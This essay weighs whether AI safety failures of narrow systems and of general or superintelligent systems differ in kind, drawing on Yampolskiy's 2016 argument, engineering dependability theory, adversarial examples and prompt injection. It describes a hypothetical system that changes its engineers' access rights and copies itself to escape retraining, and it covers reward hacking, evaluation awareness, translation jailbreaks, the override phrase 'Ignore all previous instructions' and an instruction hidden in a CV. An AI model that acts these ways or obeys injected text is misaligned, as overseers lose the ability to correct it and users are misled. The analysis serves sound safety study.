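# Narrow AI safety and AGI safety: do their failures differ in kind or only in scale?

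## What would it mean for AI failures to differ in kind?

AI safety is the field that studies how artificial intelligence systems cause harm and how people can prevent it. Most AI systems of the past did one job, such as filtering mail or recognising faces, and failed at it fairly often. Researchers disagree about whether the failures of more general systems will be larger versions of the same thing or something else altogether. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, took the second view, arguing that a narrow system's failure matters about as much as a security breach while a single failure of a general one could be final. (Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. His co-author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is evidently a joke about word-processing software.)

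If a spam filter sends a job interview invitation to the junk folder, the applicant may find it two days late, but someone can mark the message as wanted and the filter's maker can adjust the software. A hypothetical general system that runs a company's computers could fail in a way that prevents correction. Its engineers discover that it is working towards something they never intended and try to retrain it, but it has already changed their access rights and copied itself to machines they do not control, so the retraining never happens. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this loss of control in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that drew on more than 100 experts. They reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

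The two cases differ most obviously in the size of the harm, but they would still differ if the sizes were reversed. Suppose the email held a medical warning and its reader died, while the runaway system only wasted electricity. The people who maintain the spam filter could still fix it, whereas the company's engineers would have lost the means to fix anything.

### Narrow, general and superintelligent systems

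Yampolskiy defines a narrow AI as a system that needs substantial redesign before it can work in another domain. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, cannot sort mail, even if someone shows it how a postal clerk works. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) can work across most domains of human thought without redesign, just as an ordinary person can cook, drive or mind children after a little teaching.

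The line between narrow and general AI is not sharp. AlphaZero, a Google program, plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level. As *AI as IA* (2025) points out, this makes it less narrow than Deep Blue, though it is hardly general. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to many tasks. But *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, cites an earlier AlphaFold as an example of superhuman skill in one domain. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel to replace the choice between narrow and general with five degrees of generality.

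Breadth is also separate from ability. Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, which learn from text to predict the next word, were general but barely articulate. A superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain, would need both breadth and ability. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring a superintelligence to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Their definition of AGI requires only that a system match the median person on most cognitive tasks.

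One theoretical measure places AGI and superintelligence on the same continuous scale. It averages a system's performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight. Nothing on that scale marks where AGI ends and superintelligence begins. So if failures do change in kind somewhere along it, the cause would have to be what a system at that level can do to the people trying to correct it, not a jump in intelligence itself.

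The general-purpose models of late 2026, which handle many kinds of task, fall between the extremes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does research mathematics, writes software and operates a computer without being redesigned for each job. It passes Yampolskiy's test, at least for desk work. It can't cook or look after children, but the best-known scheme for grading AGI, by Morris and colleagues, does not require physical skill for generality. Such a model can also run as an agent, a system that takes many steps and uses tools to reach a goal with little human direction.

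Astra is not a superintelligence, because its abilities are too uneven. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but only 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. People disagree about whether Astra is AGI, partly because, as AGI Society notes, no test for AGI is generally accepted. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks the company has reached AGI. Genewein and colleagues, who apply a stricter standard than Yampolskiy's, rate current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that most experts still class ChatGPT as narrow, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own definition of narrow AI as a system that performs a single function.

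### Safety, security and misalignment

A safety failure is harm that comes from what the system itself does, with or without an attacker, as when a patient follows a chatbot's wrong medical advice. A security failure is harm that comes from someone defeating a system's protections, as when a hacker takes over the steering of a driverless car. If the car then crashes, the event is both a safety failure and a security failure. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, separate the terms more sharply by intent, using "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attacks. They accept that each kind of failure can lead to the other.

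Their best example is sending messages. A sender on a noisy line adds a checksum, a number computed from the message, and the receiver repeats the computation to detect accidental damage. The checksum is useless against an attacker who rewrites the message, because she can compute a new one to match. To detect her changes, the sender and receiver need to include a secret key in the calculation. A longer checksum would catch more accidental errors, but she could still compute a matching one. The two problems differ in kind in a practical sense, because strengthening the remedy for one does nothing about the other.

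Misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A change like this, between the situations a system trained on and those it meets in use, is called a distribution shift. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. In one example from Yampolskiy's paper, a football-playing program touched the ball repeatedly because each touch earned credit for possession.

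Each program did something its training had rewarded, rather than breaking down as a bridge or a hard disk does. Engineers knew this sort of trouble before machine learning made it common. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie et al., 2004), a standard reference, counts it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification was wrong. Machine learning adds a difficulty because the goal may not appear in any document or line of code, so an inspector has no obvious place to look for it.

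### Four respects in which failures can differ

Apart from how much damage they do, two failures can differ in their cause, the chance of detecting the fault before it does harm, the chance of recovering afterwards, and how reliable the system has to be. All four criteria come from ordinary engineering. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) instead sorts AI failures by consequences, human intention, preventability and the stage of the product's life at which the fault was introduced. It classifies the failure of the Uber car whose software dismissed a pedestrian as a false alarm as a negligent one that physically harmed an individual, was preventable with some difficulty and was introduced in testing. The scheme does not cover recovery, though Yampolskiy's contrast between narrow and general AI depends on it.

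The **cause** of a failure can be anything from a typing error to an attack. Avizienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, including whether someone meant harm, whether the fault arose in development or in use, and whether it lay inside or outside the system. These viewpoints yield 256 combinations, of which they consider 31 likely. Misalignment and distribution shift fit among the non-malicious faults.

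A failure's **detectability** does not track its seriousness. The spam filter's failures are trivial but hard to detect, because it gives no warning when it discards a good message. Avizienis and colleagues would class that as an unsignalled failure, and they call a flaw that is present but not yet noticed a latent error. Testing is the usual way to find such flaws, but it is less reliable when a model recognises that it is, or may be, under test. This is called evaluation awareness, and it means that good behaviour in the test may reveal little about behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

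**Recoverability** depends on whether anyone is left in a position to correct a failure, not on the size of the loss. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading took about 9% off the Dow Jones index, but the fall lasted only 36 minutes. In 2015 a robot in a car plant grabbed a worker and killed him. His death was permanent, but the failure was recoverable in this sense because the plant's engineers could still change the robot so that it did not happen again. The older engineering vocabulary hardly allows for irrecoverable failures. Avizienis and colleagues define an outage as lasting until someone restores the service, and they assume that maintenance involves an outside agent, such as a technician with test equipment.

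**The required standard** is the failure rate that people will accept, and it depends on how much harm a failure would do. Engineers set a maximum acceptable probability for each level of severity. In avionics the design target is a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, according to *Dependability foundations*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Pisa. Nobody requires a spam filter to be that reliable. High standards are also expensive. The plan for a new American air traffic control system at first allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, but a new contract in 1994 raised the limit to five minutes.

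Whether a system is usable at all can depend on how reliable it must be. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, reports that GPT-6 Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but only on tasks of about 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. Defence in depth is one way to reach a high standard with imperfect parts. It arranges several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Three independent safeguards that each miss one case in a hundred will together miss one in a million, but this calculation no longer holds if they share a weakness.

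Failures can match in one of these respects and differ in another. The failures of the coin-collecting agent and the imagined company system could have the same cause, a training process in which the right goal and a wrong one produced identical behaviour. Yet researchers can retrain the agent, while the company's engineers cannot retrain their system. Two driverless cars can also leave identical wrecks, one because a hacker took control and the other because the software misread the road, and the fixes needed to prevent another crash will have almost nothing in common.

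### How a difference of degree becomes a difference in kind

Suppose a firm has $10 million in reserve. If it loses $1 million, it will barely notice. If it loses $9 million, it will lay people off, change its methods and perhaps earn the money back. If it loses $11 million, it is bankrupt. The difference between losing $9 million and $11 million is much smaller than the difference between losing $1 million and $9 million, but it matters far more because a bankrupt firm can't learn from what happened. The consequences differ in kind even though the losses differ only in amount, and the size of the reserve sets the threshold.

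Crossing the threshold also changes how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a firm has a 1% chance of a mishap each year. If each mishap costs $1 million and the firm can afford it, the firm will lose about $1 million on average over a century, and halving the risk halves the expected loss. If the mishap would ruin the firm, its chance of surviving the century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of surviving, the firm must cut the yearly risk to about 0.01%, a hundredth of its original level, even though the mishap has the same cause and initial likelihood in both cases.

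Avizienis and colleagues define a catastrophic failure as one whose harm is "orders of magnitude, or even incommensurably, higher" than the benefit of correct service. This definition allows for a difference in scale, measured in orders of magnitude, or a difference in kind, since no amount of benefit can offset an incommensurable harm.

Such thresholds vary and can be raised. A loss that closes a corner shop would not trouble a bank, and a shop can build up savings. A society can likewise become more resilient, meaning better able to absorb, limit and recover from failures that nobody prevented. A failure can also be final for one party but not for others. Bankruptcy is final for the firm, but its creditors recover part of their money and its competitors study the mistake. An AI failure could destroy a company, or even kill a great many people, and still leave others able to find the cause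 and change the design. A general system's failure would be final in Yampolskiy's sense only if nobody was left who could do this.

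## What is the original argument, and how does it run?

The comparison between narrow and general AI takes up one short section of the 2016 paper, between a catalogue of past failures and a gloomy conclusion. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker do not number their premises, but the argument comes down to six steps:

1. Every security system eventually fails.
2. When a narrow AI fails, the damage is about as serious as that of an ordinary security breach. Someone loses money or privacy, or occasionally a life.
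3. A single failure of a superintelligent system may end humanity.
4. The makers of such a system get no second chance, cannot fail by halves and cannot run a useful test beforehand.
5. They must therefore aim for zero failures, whereas security engineers aim only to reduce the number of successful attacks.
6. Because every security system eventually fails, nobody can achieve zero failures, and nobody can make such a system permanently safe.

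The first four steps are premises, and the last two follow from them if an AI's safeguards count as a security system. Yampolskiy assumes they do because he sees AI safety as partly a contest with an adversary, like cryptography. The conclusion does not depend on the second step. If narrow failures were far worse than security breaches, superintelligence would be no safer, though the contrast between narrow and general AI would be weaker.

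### The claim that every safeguard fails

Yampolskiy calls the first step the "Fundamental Theorem of Security". He infers it from historical examples of forged signatures, picked locks, escapes from maximum-security prisons and broken cryptographic protocols, so it isn't a theorem in the mathematical sense. He adds that anyone whose system has not failed should just wait longer, which means that no working safeguard could count as a counterexample.

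A safeguard can also last forever even if its risk of failure never reaches zero. If it has a constant 1% chance of failing each year, it will almost certainly fail eventually. But if engineers halve the risk every year, the yearly chances are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which never add up to more than 2%, so the safeguard has at least a 98% chance of lasting forever.

Yampolskiy would reply that the risk won't fall like this, because an advanced AI keeps learning, modifies itself and meets hostile people. He made the point in a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, where he compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. But physicists rule out perpetual motion from the laws of thermodynamics, and there is no comparable law about software. He needs a reason to think that safeguards will always improve more slowly than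 the systems they guard.

Yampolskiy's second argument for pessimism uses a method from theoretical computer science. Researchers there often reduce a difficult problem to a better-understood one, so that a solution to the second would also solve the first. He reduces AGI safety to what he calls the Safe Human Problem, which is making sure that one particular person is safe. Laws, religion, education and punishment have not achieved this in thousands of years, so he expects no more success with machines.

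This reduction runs in the wrong direction. It would show that a method for making people safe also works on AGI, but AGI could still be the easier of the two to make safe. To show that AGI safety is at least as hard, he would have to argue that a method for making AGI safe would also work on people. That is doubtful, since he concedes that changing a program's code is in practice simpler than changing a person's DNA. He defers the formal version of the argument, so the Safe Human Problem is only an analogy.

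### Why there would be no second try

Yampolskiy told Fridman that the victim of a hack gets a new password and a new credit card and moves on, whereas after an existential catastrophe nobody is left to recover in a similar way. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks the interview down into premises, classes this contrast as an explicit factual claim. It is true almost by definition, because a catastrophe that people could recover from would not be existential. The dispute is over whether a given AI failure would be existential.

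The 2016 paper claims only that a superintelligent system's failure *may* be existential. That possibility is enough to make zero failures a sensible aim, just as one loaded chamber in six is enough reason to refuse Russian roulette. But it doesn't establish that the makers have only one chance, since they could learn from a failure that turned out to be survivable.

Yampolskiy also argues that superintelligence safety can't fail partially. A database breach may expose only a few records, but in his view a superintelligence is either safe and controlled or it isn't. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) rejects this view and treats loss of control as a matter of degree, possible even with systems far below superintelligence.

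Yampolskiy argues in more detail against testing. Software companies often release a nearly finished product to experienced users, who report the faults they find. He thinks this would be reckless with a superintelligent system, and he doubts that testers would know what to look for. In September 2026, on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he gave the example of a tool that books flights. A tester can check that it never picks a departure later than the date the passenger needs to arrive. There is no such list of checks for a system that invents new physics. He added that the test itself had become dangerous, because a capable enough system could escape before anyone decided whether to release it.

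### The timeline of failures

Yampolskiy's historical evidence is a list of 16 AI failures. It begins in 1959 with the General Problem Solver, a program that failed to solve real-world problems, and ends in 2016 with a Microsoft chatbot that became abusive on Twitter. The list also includes a Soviet early-warning system that falsely reported a nuclear attack in 1983. In another entry, from 2011, someone told a voice assistant to "call me an ambulance," and it began addressing its user as Ambulance.

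He excluded three types of cases. He left out ordinary bugs and design mistakes because he wanted only failures of the intelligence that a system was supposed to show. He left out repeats, listing each kind of failure only at its first occurrence. He also left out hacking and other deliberate causes, which is odd in a paper about cybersecurity. Without security failures to compare against, the list cannot show that narrow AI failures are about as serious as security failures.

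Yampolskiy finds an exponential trend in the list and predicts that failures will become steadily more frequent and more serious. But his entries don't fit an exponential curve, which would have a constant doubling time. The running total took 30 years to double from three in 1983 to six in 2013, then doubled again within three years, passing twelve in 2016. Ten of the 16 entries date from 2015 and 2016.

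The way he gathered the examples could produce that jump on its own. Most of the entries for 2015 and 2016 are based on online news stories, and Yampolskiy thanks his Facebook and Twitter contacts for suggesting cases. People asked in 2016 for examples of AI failures will mostly remember recent ones. The list has no entries between 1983 and 2010, although spam filters and machine translation came into everyday use in those years. Yampolskiy mentions the mistakes of both in his text, but neither has an entry.

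A later version of the list makes the curator's influence easier to see. In Mind Matters' *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually* (2020), Yampolskiy expanded the list to 20 entries and repeated the claim of an exponential trend. Three of the four additions come from 2015 and 2016, and the list still stops in 2016. Because it includes no failures from the four years before the article appeared, it can't be read as a measure of how often AI fails.

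Because these rules count only the first occurrence of each kind of failure, even a complete list would measure how often new kinds appear, not how often failures happen. The number of new kinds depends on how finely the curator divides them. The 2020 list has separate entries for software that labelled black people as gorillas, a program for predicting reoffending that "acted racist" and a beauty-contest judge that marked down dark-skinned entrants, which another curator might have counted as one kind of failure.

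The number of systems in use matters too. If ten times as many systems are running and each fails half as often, there are five times as many failures even though the technology has become more reliable. Finding a trend would require a fixed definition of failure, an equally thorough search of every year and an estimate of how much people used AI.

The list is no better evidence that failures are becoming more serious. Its most worrying entry, the false nuclear alarm, dates from 1983. The entries for 2016 include a fatal car crash, but also a Go program that lost a game to a human champion.

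The examples do show that AI systems of many kinds have failed, often in ways their designers did not expect. Yampolskiy draws from them the rule that "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." He uses it to predict that joke-writing software will sometimes be unfunny and that a Mars robot will misjudge the ground and fall into a crater. These predictions are likely to be right, but the rule covers only some of the failures on his list. In the 1982 entry, a program designed to make discoveries found a way to cheat, and in 2016 the characters in a video game designed weapons that nobody had authorised. The problem in both cases was something extra that the software did, as it is in the failures he fears most from a superintelligence. In an example he gave in 2026, a system freezes the planet to make its computers run more efficiently, and it might still be doing the task it was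 designed for very well.

Yampolskiy describes AGI as a superset of all narrow AIs. He infers that it would have all their failures, further failures that arise when those combine, and new "super-failures" that might threaten humanity. But a system that can do everything a set of narrow programs can do need not share their faults, just as an accountant can do a calculator's sums without having its wiring problems. Some failures even come from being narrow. The assistant that renamed its user Ambulance lacked the ordinary knowledge of emergencies that a general system would have.

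### From a research programme to a ban

Much of the argument predates the timeline. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Yampolskiy and Fox called research on narrow AI, such as mail sorting and spellchecking, ethical and free of existential risk. They called AGI research without careful safety design unethical, and they wanted review boards to decide which group each proposal belonged in. Their grand challenge for the field was to develop a safety mechanism that would still work after an AI had redesigned itself thousands of times, and they warned that a single bug would cancel any guarantee.

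At that stage Yampolskiy still treated this as an engineering problem. He and Fox hoped to build machines with stable goals that favoured human welfare, preferably with a mathematical proof that the machines were safe. They knew of obstacles, including Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness. This may prevent an AI from proving that its successors are safe. By 2016 Yampolskiy had decided that every step on the way to a safe AGI was impossible, and that the best anyone could hope for was a system that was probably safe.

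In *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, the journal version of the 2016 paper, Yampolskiy (2018) kept the contrast between narrow and general AI almost word for word and presented the work as a first attempt at a public data set of AI failures. His *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* develops the sixth step into a separate thesis, that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and collects arguments and evidence for it from several fields.

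His premises have barely changed since. In April 2026 he told the interview programme Triggernometry (2026) that a superintelligence must make no mistakes because one mistake could be the last. He put more emphasis than before on the move from tools to agents, which can cause harm without a malicious human misusing them.

In 2016 he saw no conceivable way to enforce a ban on AGI, and he thought a small team might build the first one in a garage. By September 2026 he was calling for a permanent ban on general superintelligence. He also believed by then that only the United States and China could build one, which makes a ban look more practical. He has consistently recommended narrow AI, which he thinks could supply most of the benefits. His usual example in 2026 was software that predicts how proteins fold.

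### AGI or superintelligence?

At the centre of the 2016 argument, Yampolskiy switches from AGI to superintelligence and back. He writes that failure is fundamentally different for AGI, supports this in the next sentence with what a *superintelligent* system might do, and then returns to AGI. The same switch appears in the abstract and in the abstract of the journal version.

The paper's definition of AGI includes any system as versatile as an average person, which is far short of superintelligence. An artificial babysitter that met this definition could do terrible harm to a family, but the definition doesn't imply that it could destroy humanity. The argument therefore covers narrow and superintelligent systems but leaves out the general systems in between, including present models such as GPT-6 Astra.

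Some of Yampolskiy's remarks suggest that systems in the gap are less dangerous. The 2016 paper allows some testing while AI is at human level, with a person playing the part of the machine, and restricts the single test run to systems beyond that level. Yampolskiy and Fox went further, suggesting that law, trade and similar pressures might be enough to restrain near-human AIs, because such systems would still gain from cooperation and have reason to avoid punishment. Yampolskiy said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that AGI already exists if the word means a system that beats the average person across common tasks. Present systems have failed many times without causing an existential catastrophe, so his claim about a single fatal failure can only be about superintelligence.

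Yampolskiy and Fox supplied the missing step in their 2012 paper, where they expected a roughly human-level machine to become superhuman soon afterwards. Greater intelligence would help the machine succeed whatever its goal, so it would have a reason to improve itself. It could add hardware and carry on the programming work its human engineers had been doing. Scott and Yampolskiy later wrote that AGI will inevitably lead to superintelligence, if only because a machine can think many times faster than a person. They called this claim less contentious than forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

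If this is right, AGI is dangerous because of what it turns into, and the speed of the change matters. Engineers would have ten years of failures by human-level systems to study if the change took ten years, but almost none if it took a week. Yampolskiy said in September 2026 that AI systems might begin improving themselves in earnest around 2027, but he did not know how long this would take.

### Growing harm and a fundamental difference

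A second tension is that Yampolskiy predicts AI failures will become more frequent and severe in proportion to the systems' capability, which is a difference of degree, yet in the same paper he calls the failures of general AI fundamentally different. Scott and Yampolskiy also lean towards a difference of degree. They describe AI safety as "an extreme subset of cybersecurity" and expect the consequences of failure to grow with the size of the task, from an unfunny joke, to hiring the wrong people, to a power grid losing its protection.

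The two claims are compatible if harm grows in step with capability and eventually crosses a threshold, as a firm's losses do when they exceed its reserves. Failures beyond the threshold would be irrecoverable, but their causes need not differ from those of smaller failures. The 2016 paper gives little reason to think they do, since it builds most failures of general AI out of failures of narrow AI.

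Yampolskiy came close to this view in 2026, when the host of The Great Simplification asked him whether AI control was a new problem or an extreme version of an old one, and he chose the latter. He said that people have never managed to make one another safe, but that a group can restrain a dangerous individual because people have roughly equal power. A group could not restrain a machine a million times smarter, he argued. On this account, the change in kind comes from the balance of power between the system and the people trying to stop it.

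But a threshold of that sort does not neatly separate narrow AI from general AI. A general system with modest abilities and no access to anything important would be well below it, while a narrow system connected to something dangerous enough could be close to it. The Soviet early-warning system did only one job, but its false alarm in 1983 could have led to a nuclear war if the officers on duty had believed it.

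## Do failures of narrow AI resemble ordinary cybersecurity failures?

In the second step of their argument, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker claim that failures of narrow AI are about as serious as security breaches, and that both usually do moderate harm. They give no figures for either claim. They also compare only the damage, so the two kinds of failure could be equally serious but have different causes and need different repairs.

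### The life of an ordinary software flaw

Many programs use a free library called libexpat to read XML, a common format for structured text. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic used its Claude models to look for flaws in software of this sort. The search found that a file with deeply nested definitions could make libexpat write data past the end of the memory reserved for that data. This is a buffer overflow, a kind of flaw that an attacker can sometimes use to take over a machine by supplying the right file.

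Any flaw is then handled in much the same way. Someone reproduces it to confirm that it is real and reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who find and change the faulty code, test that the bad file is now harmless and that everything else still works, and release a new version. CERT/CC's *CVD Guide*, a handbook on reporting flaws, counts distributing and deploying the patch as separate steps, because a patch does nothing for people who haven't installed it. The flaw also gets a public number so that everyone can refer to the same one. The public record of the libexpat flaw gives the function, file and line number (5957).

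The cycle can be slow. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629 of those flaws, about one in eight, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). False alarms probably explain only part of the gap. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, though Anthropic sent most of the reports without such a review.

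*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) treats patching as routine maintenance and "a cost of doing business". An organisation can take this attitude because it usually survives a breach. The attacker gets some of the data or machines, and the patch then protects everyone else who runs the same code.

### Where narrow AI follows the pattern

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, repeat the comparison with cybersecurity and add that AI can do harm only with the power people give it. A spam filter, for example, controls only where messages go, so it can lose a message but can't empty the recipient's bank account.

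Developers of narrow systems also get many tries. If a filter sorts a million messages a day and gets a thousand wrong, they can study those mistakes and check whether the next version makes fewer. They can also learn from other people's failures through the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI systems, much as public registers collect software flaws.

The two collections hold different information, though. A software record describes a flaw, often before anyone has exploited it, in enough detail for the maintainers to fix it. An AI incident report describes an event, such as a patrol robot running into a child, and another robot maker can't tell from it which part of its own product to change.

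### No attacker and no faulty line

Most AI failures on record needed no attacker, whereas a buffer overflow causes a security failure only if someone exploits it. In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents then in the database and found some degree of malice in only eight. In five of those, a person manipulated or hacked a system. The other three were a fake recording of a public official made with AI, a video-game AI that exploited a bug to overpower human players, and rival bots that kept undoing each other's edits on Wikipedia. The count predates the chatbots that gave the public an easy target, and it would miss any attack that nobody noticed.

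Ordinary software fails without an attacker too. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a routine update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike found that the update referred to 21 inputs but the program supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory it should not have accessed. The company withdrew the update within 78 minutes and later added a check on the number of inputs.

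Engineers can't repair most AI failures in this way. A programmer writes ordinary software as a list of instructions, but machine learning produces a learned function, a calculation containing thousands or billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers gradually until the outputs match a set of examples. The answers can be wrong even when every line of the code that performs the calculation is correct.

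When Google's photo software labelled black people as gorillas in 2015, engineers could not fix the error by correcting a single line of code. Wired reported in 2018 that Google had stopped the software from using the label, even for photographs of gorillas. Engineers more often retrain such a system on better examples. This may fix the reported mistake, but it changes many of the system's parameters at once and can cause new mistakes elsewhere, which can be found only by retesting the whole system.

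This kind of failure is older than modern neural networks. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "bursting" in adaptive controllers, devices that ran machinery while continually updating their estimates of how it would respond. If the machinery ran smoothly for a long time, the steady signal carried too little information to keep the estimates accurate, and they drifted until the machinery suddenly began to oscillate. The oscillation supplied the missing information, so the estimates recovered and the oscillation stopped. An engineer who inspected the controller afterwards would find it working normally.

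### Adversarial examples

People can also attack learned functions. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, which researchers began to study in 2013, a photograph looks unchanged to a person, but an image classifier confidently mislabels it.

A simplified classifier shows how this is possible. Suppose it multiplies each of 100,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. A photograph of a cat scores 0.5. An attacker who knows the weights changes every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), in the direction that lowers the total. Nobody can see the difference, but the total falls by 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1, to −0.5, so the classifier no longer answers "cat".

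Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.003, so an engineer who tested the classifier with random noise would conclude that it was very reliable. Williams and Yampolskiy draw the same lesson from an experiment by Uesato and colleagues, who searched for the most harmful disturbances to a trained agent and found failures that it would hardly ever have met by chance.

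Ilyas and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy summarise, argued that this failure occurs because classifiers rely on patterns that people can't see but that do predict what is in a picture, including pictures from other collections. An attacker can alter these patterns without changing anything a person would notice. Developers can train a classifier to ignore them, but it then gets more ordinary pictures wrong, whereas fixing a bug in libexpat does not make it worse at reading XML.

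No one has found a general fix. For some image classifiers, researchers can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the classifier's answer for a particular picture, but the proof does not cover larger changes or other kinds of change. Language models have a similar problem. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, describe an arms race in which attacks are far easier to invent than defences. Users got forbidden requests past a model's safety training by translating them into another language or a simple code. Developers blocked such tricks one at a time, but similar ones kept working. From September 2022 to July 2024, users could override the developer's instructions to OpenAI's leading models by typing "Ignore all previous instructions".

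### Prompt injection

Typing that phrase is a simple form of prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into the text that a language model reads. The attacker does not need access to the model. If a recruiter asks a language model to score job applications, a candidate can hide a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve the application.

Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The argument depends on how engineers fixed SQL injection.

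SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. A careless programmer might build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a search box. If the visitor types a name followed by a command to show every password, the database will carry out that command too. The programmer can prevent this by sending the command with a blank in it and the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the text as a name to look up, even if it looks like a command.

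Language models have no such blank. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV as a single run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the CV as data, or train the model to prioritise the recruiter's instructions. Both measures reduce the risk, but they rely on learned tendencies, so neither guarantees that the model won't follow instructions in the CV. David C thinks developers may never fully solve the problem, and calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its special powers.

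The most useful protection therefore lies outside the model, in restricting what it can do. While it is reading a stranger's email, it should have no powers that its owner would deny to the stranger. An attacker can get a false summary from a model that can only summarise the email, but may be able to get money from one that can also make payments. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where even the remaining risk is too great.

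SQL injection has not disappeared either. David C says it is now rare on websites, but Anthropic's dashboard lists three cases from 2026. One of them, in the publishing platform Ghost, let people read the database without logging in. Programmers still have to remember to use the complete fix for SQL injection, but it was available to Ghost's developers, and the recruiter has no equivalent.

Williams-King and colleagues prefer to compare prompt injection with memory corruption, the family of flaws that includes buffer overflows. Programmers spent decades inventing defences for C and C++, but attackers kept getting round them. The lasting solutions were to prove the code correct or to switch to a language, such as Rust, that rules out these errors. If this is the better comparison, prompt injection is a weakness of how people build language models today, and a different design might remove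 it.

The recruiter's tool does one job, but the model inside it can do many others, so this is not strictly a failure of narrow AI. The attack is so useful because of that versatility. A spam filter can only classify a message as spam or not spam. Someone who fools it can get junk into an inbox, but can't make it forward the owner's correspondence.

### How bad can a narrow failure be?

"Moderate" fairly describes the typical security failure, but the worst ones do far more damage. In June 2017 the destructive program NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting package to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. The CrowdStrike outage cost the largest American companies about $5.4 billion, according to the insurance firm Parametrix.

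The narrow systems on Yampolskiy's timeline show a similar range. On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning computers reported an incoming American missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve hundreds. He waited for radar confirmation, which never came. A rare alignment between the sun and the satellites' orbits had caused sunlight on high clouds to register as missiles. Engineers later corrected the error by checking the readings against another satellite.

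This failure was ordinary in its cause and its repair. But Soviet strategy called for an immediate counter-attack if missiles were on their way, so the engineers might not have had the chance to make that repair. Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the warning, and nobody can say how close the false alarm came to starting a war.

Most of the value lost in the flash crash of May 2010, which Yampolskiy and Spellchecker call a trillion-dollar crash, was recovered within the hour. American regulators traced the crash partly to a program selling a large block of futures for an investment fund. The program set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. When other automated traders began passing the contracts rapidly among themselves, the volume rose, so the program sold even faster. An automatic five-second pause in the futures market helped to stop the fall, and the exchanges later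 cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices.

Neither of these systems used machine learning, so whether they count as AI failures depends on the definition. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker note that, under the most extreme interpretation, any program with an "if" statement is a narrow AI and all its bugs are AI failures. The CrowdStrike crash, which was caused by a bug with no attacker involved, would then count too. A stricter definition would exclude the false nuclear alarm, the most worrying entry on the timeline, and "moderate" would describe the remaining entries better.

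A 2022 study shows a different route to serious harm. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used machine learning to search for new drugs and had its software avoid toxic molecules. To find out how easily someone could misuse the software, the company's researchers made it seek toxic molecules instead. Within hours it had proposed thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. The researchers made none of them and did not examine whether anyone could, so the study provides little evidence of how much closer the software would bring someone to a working weapon.

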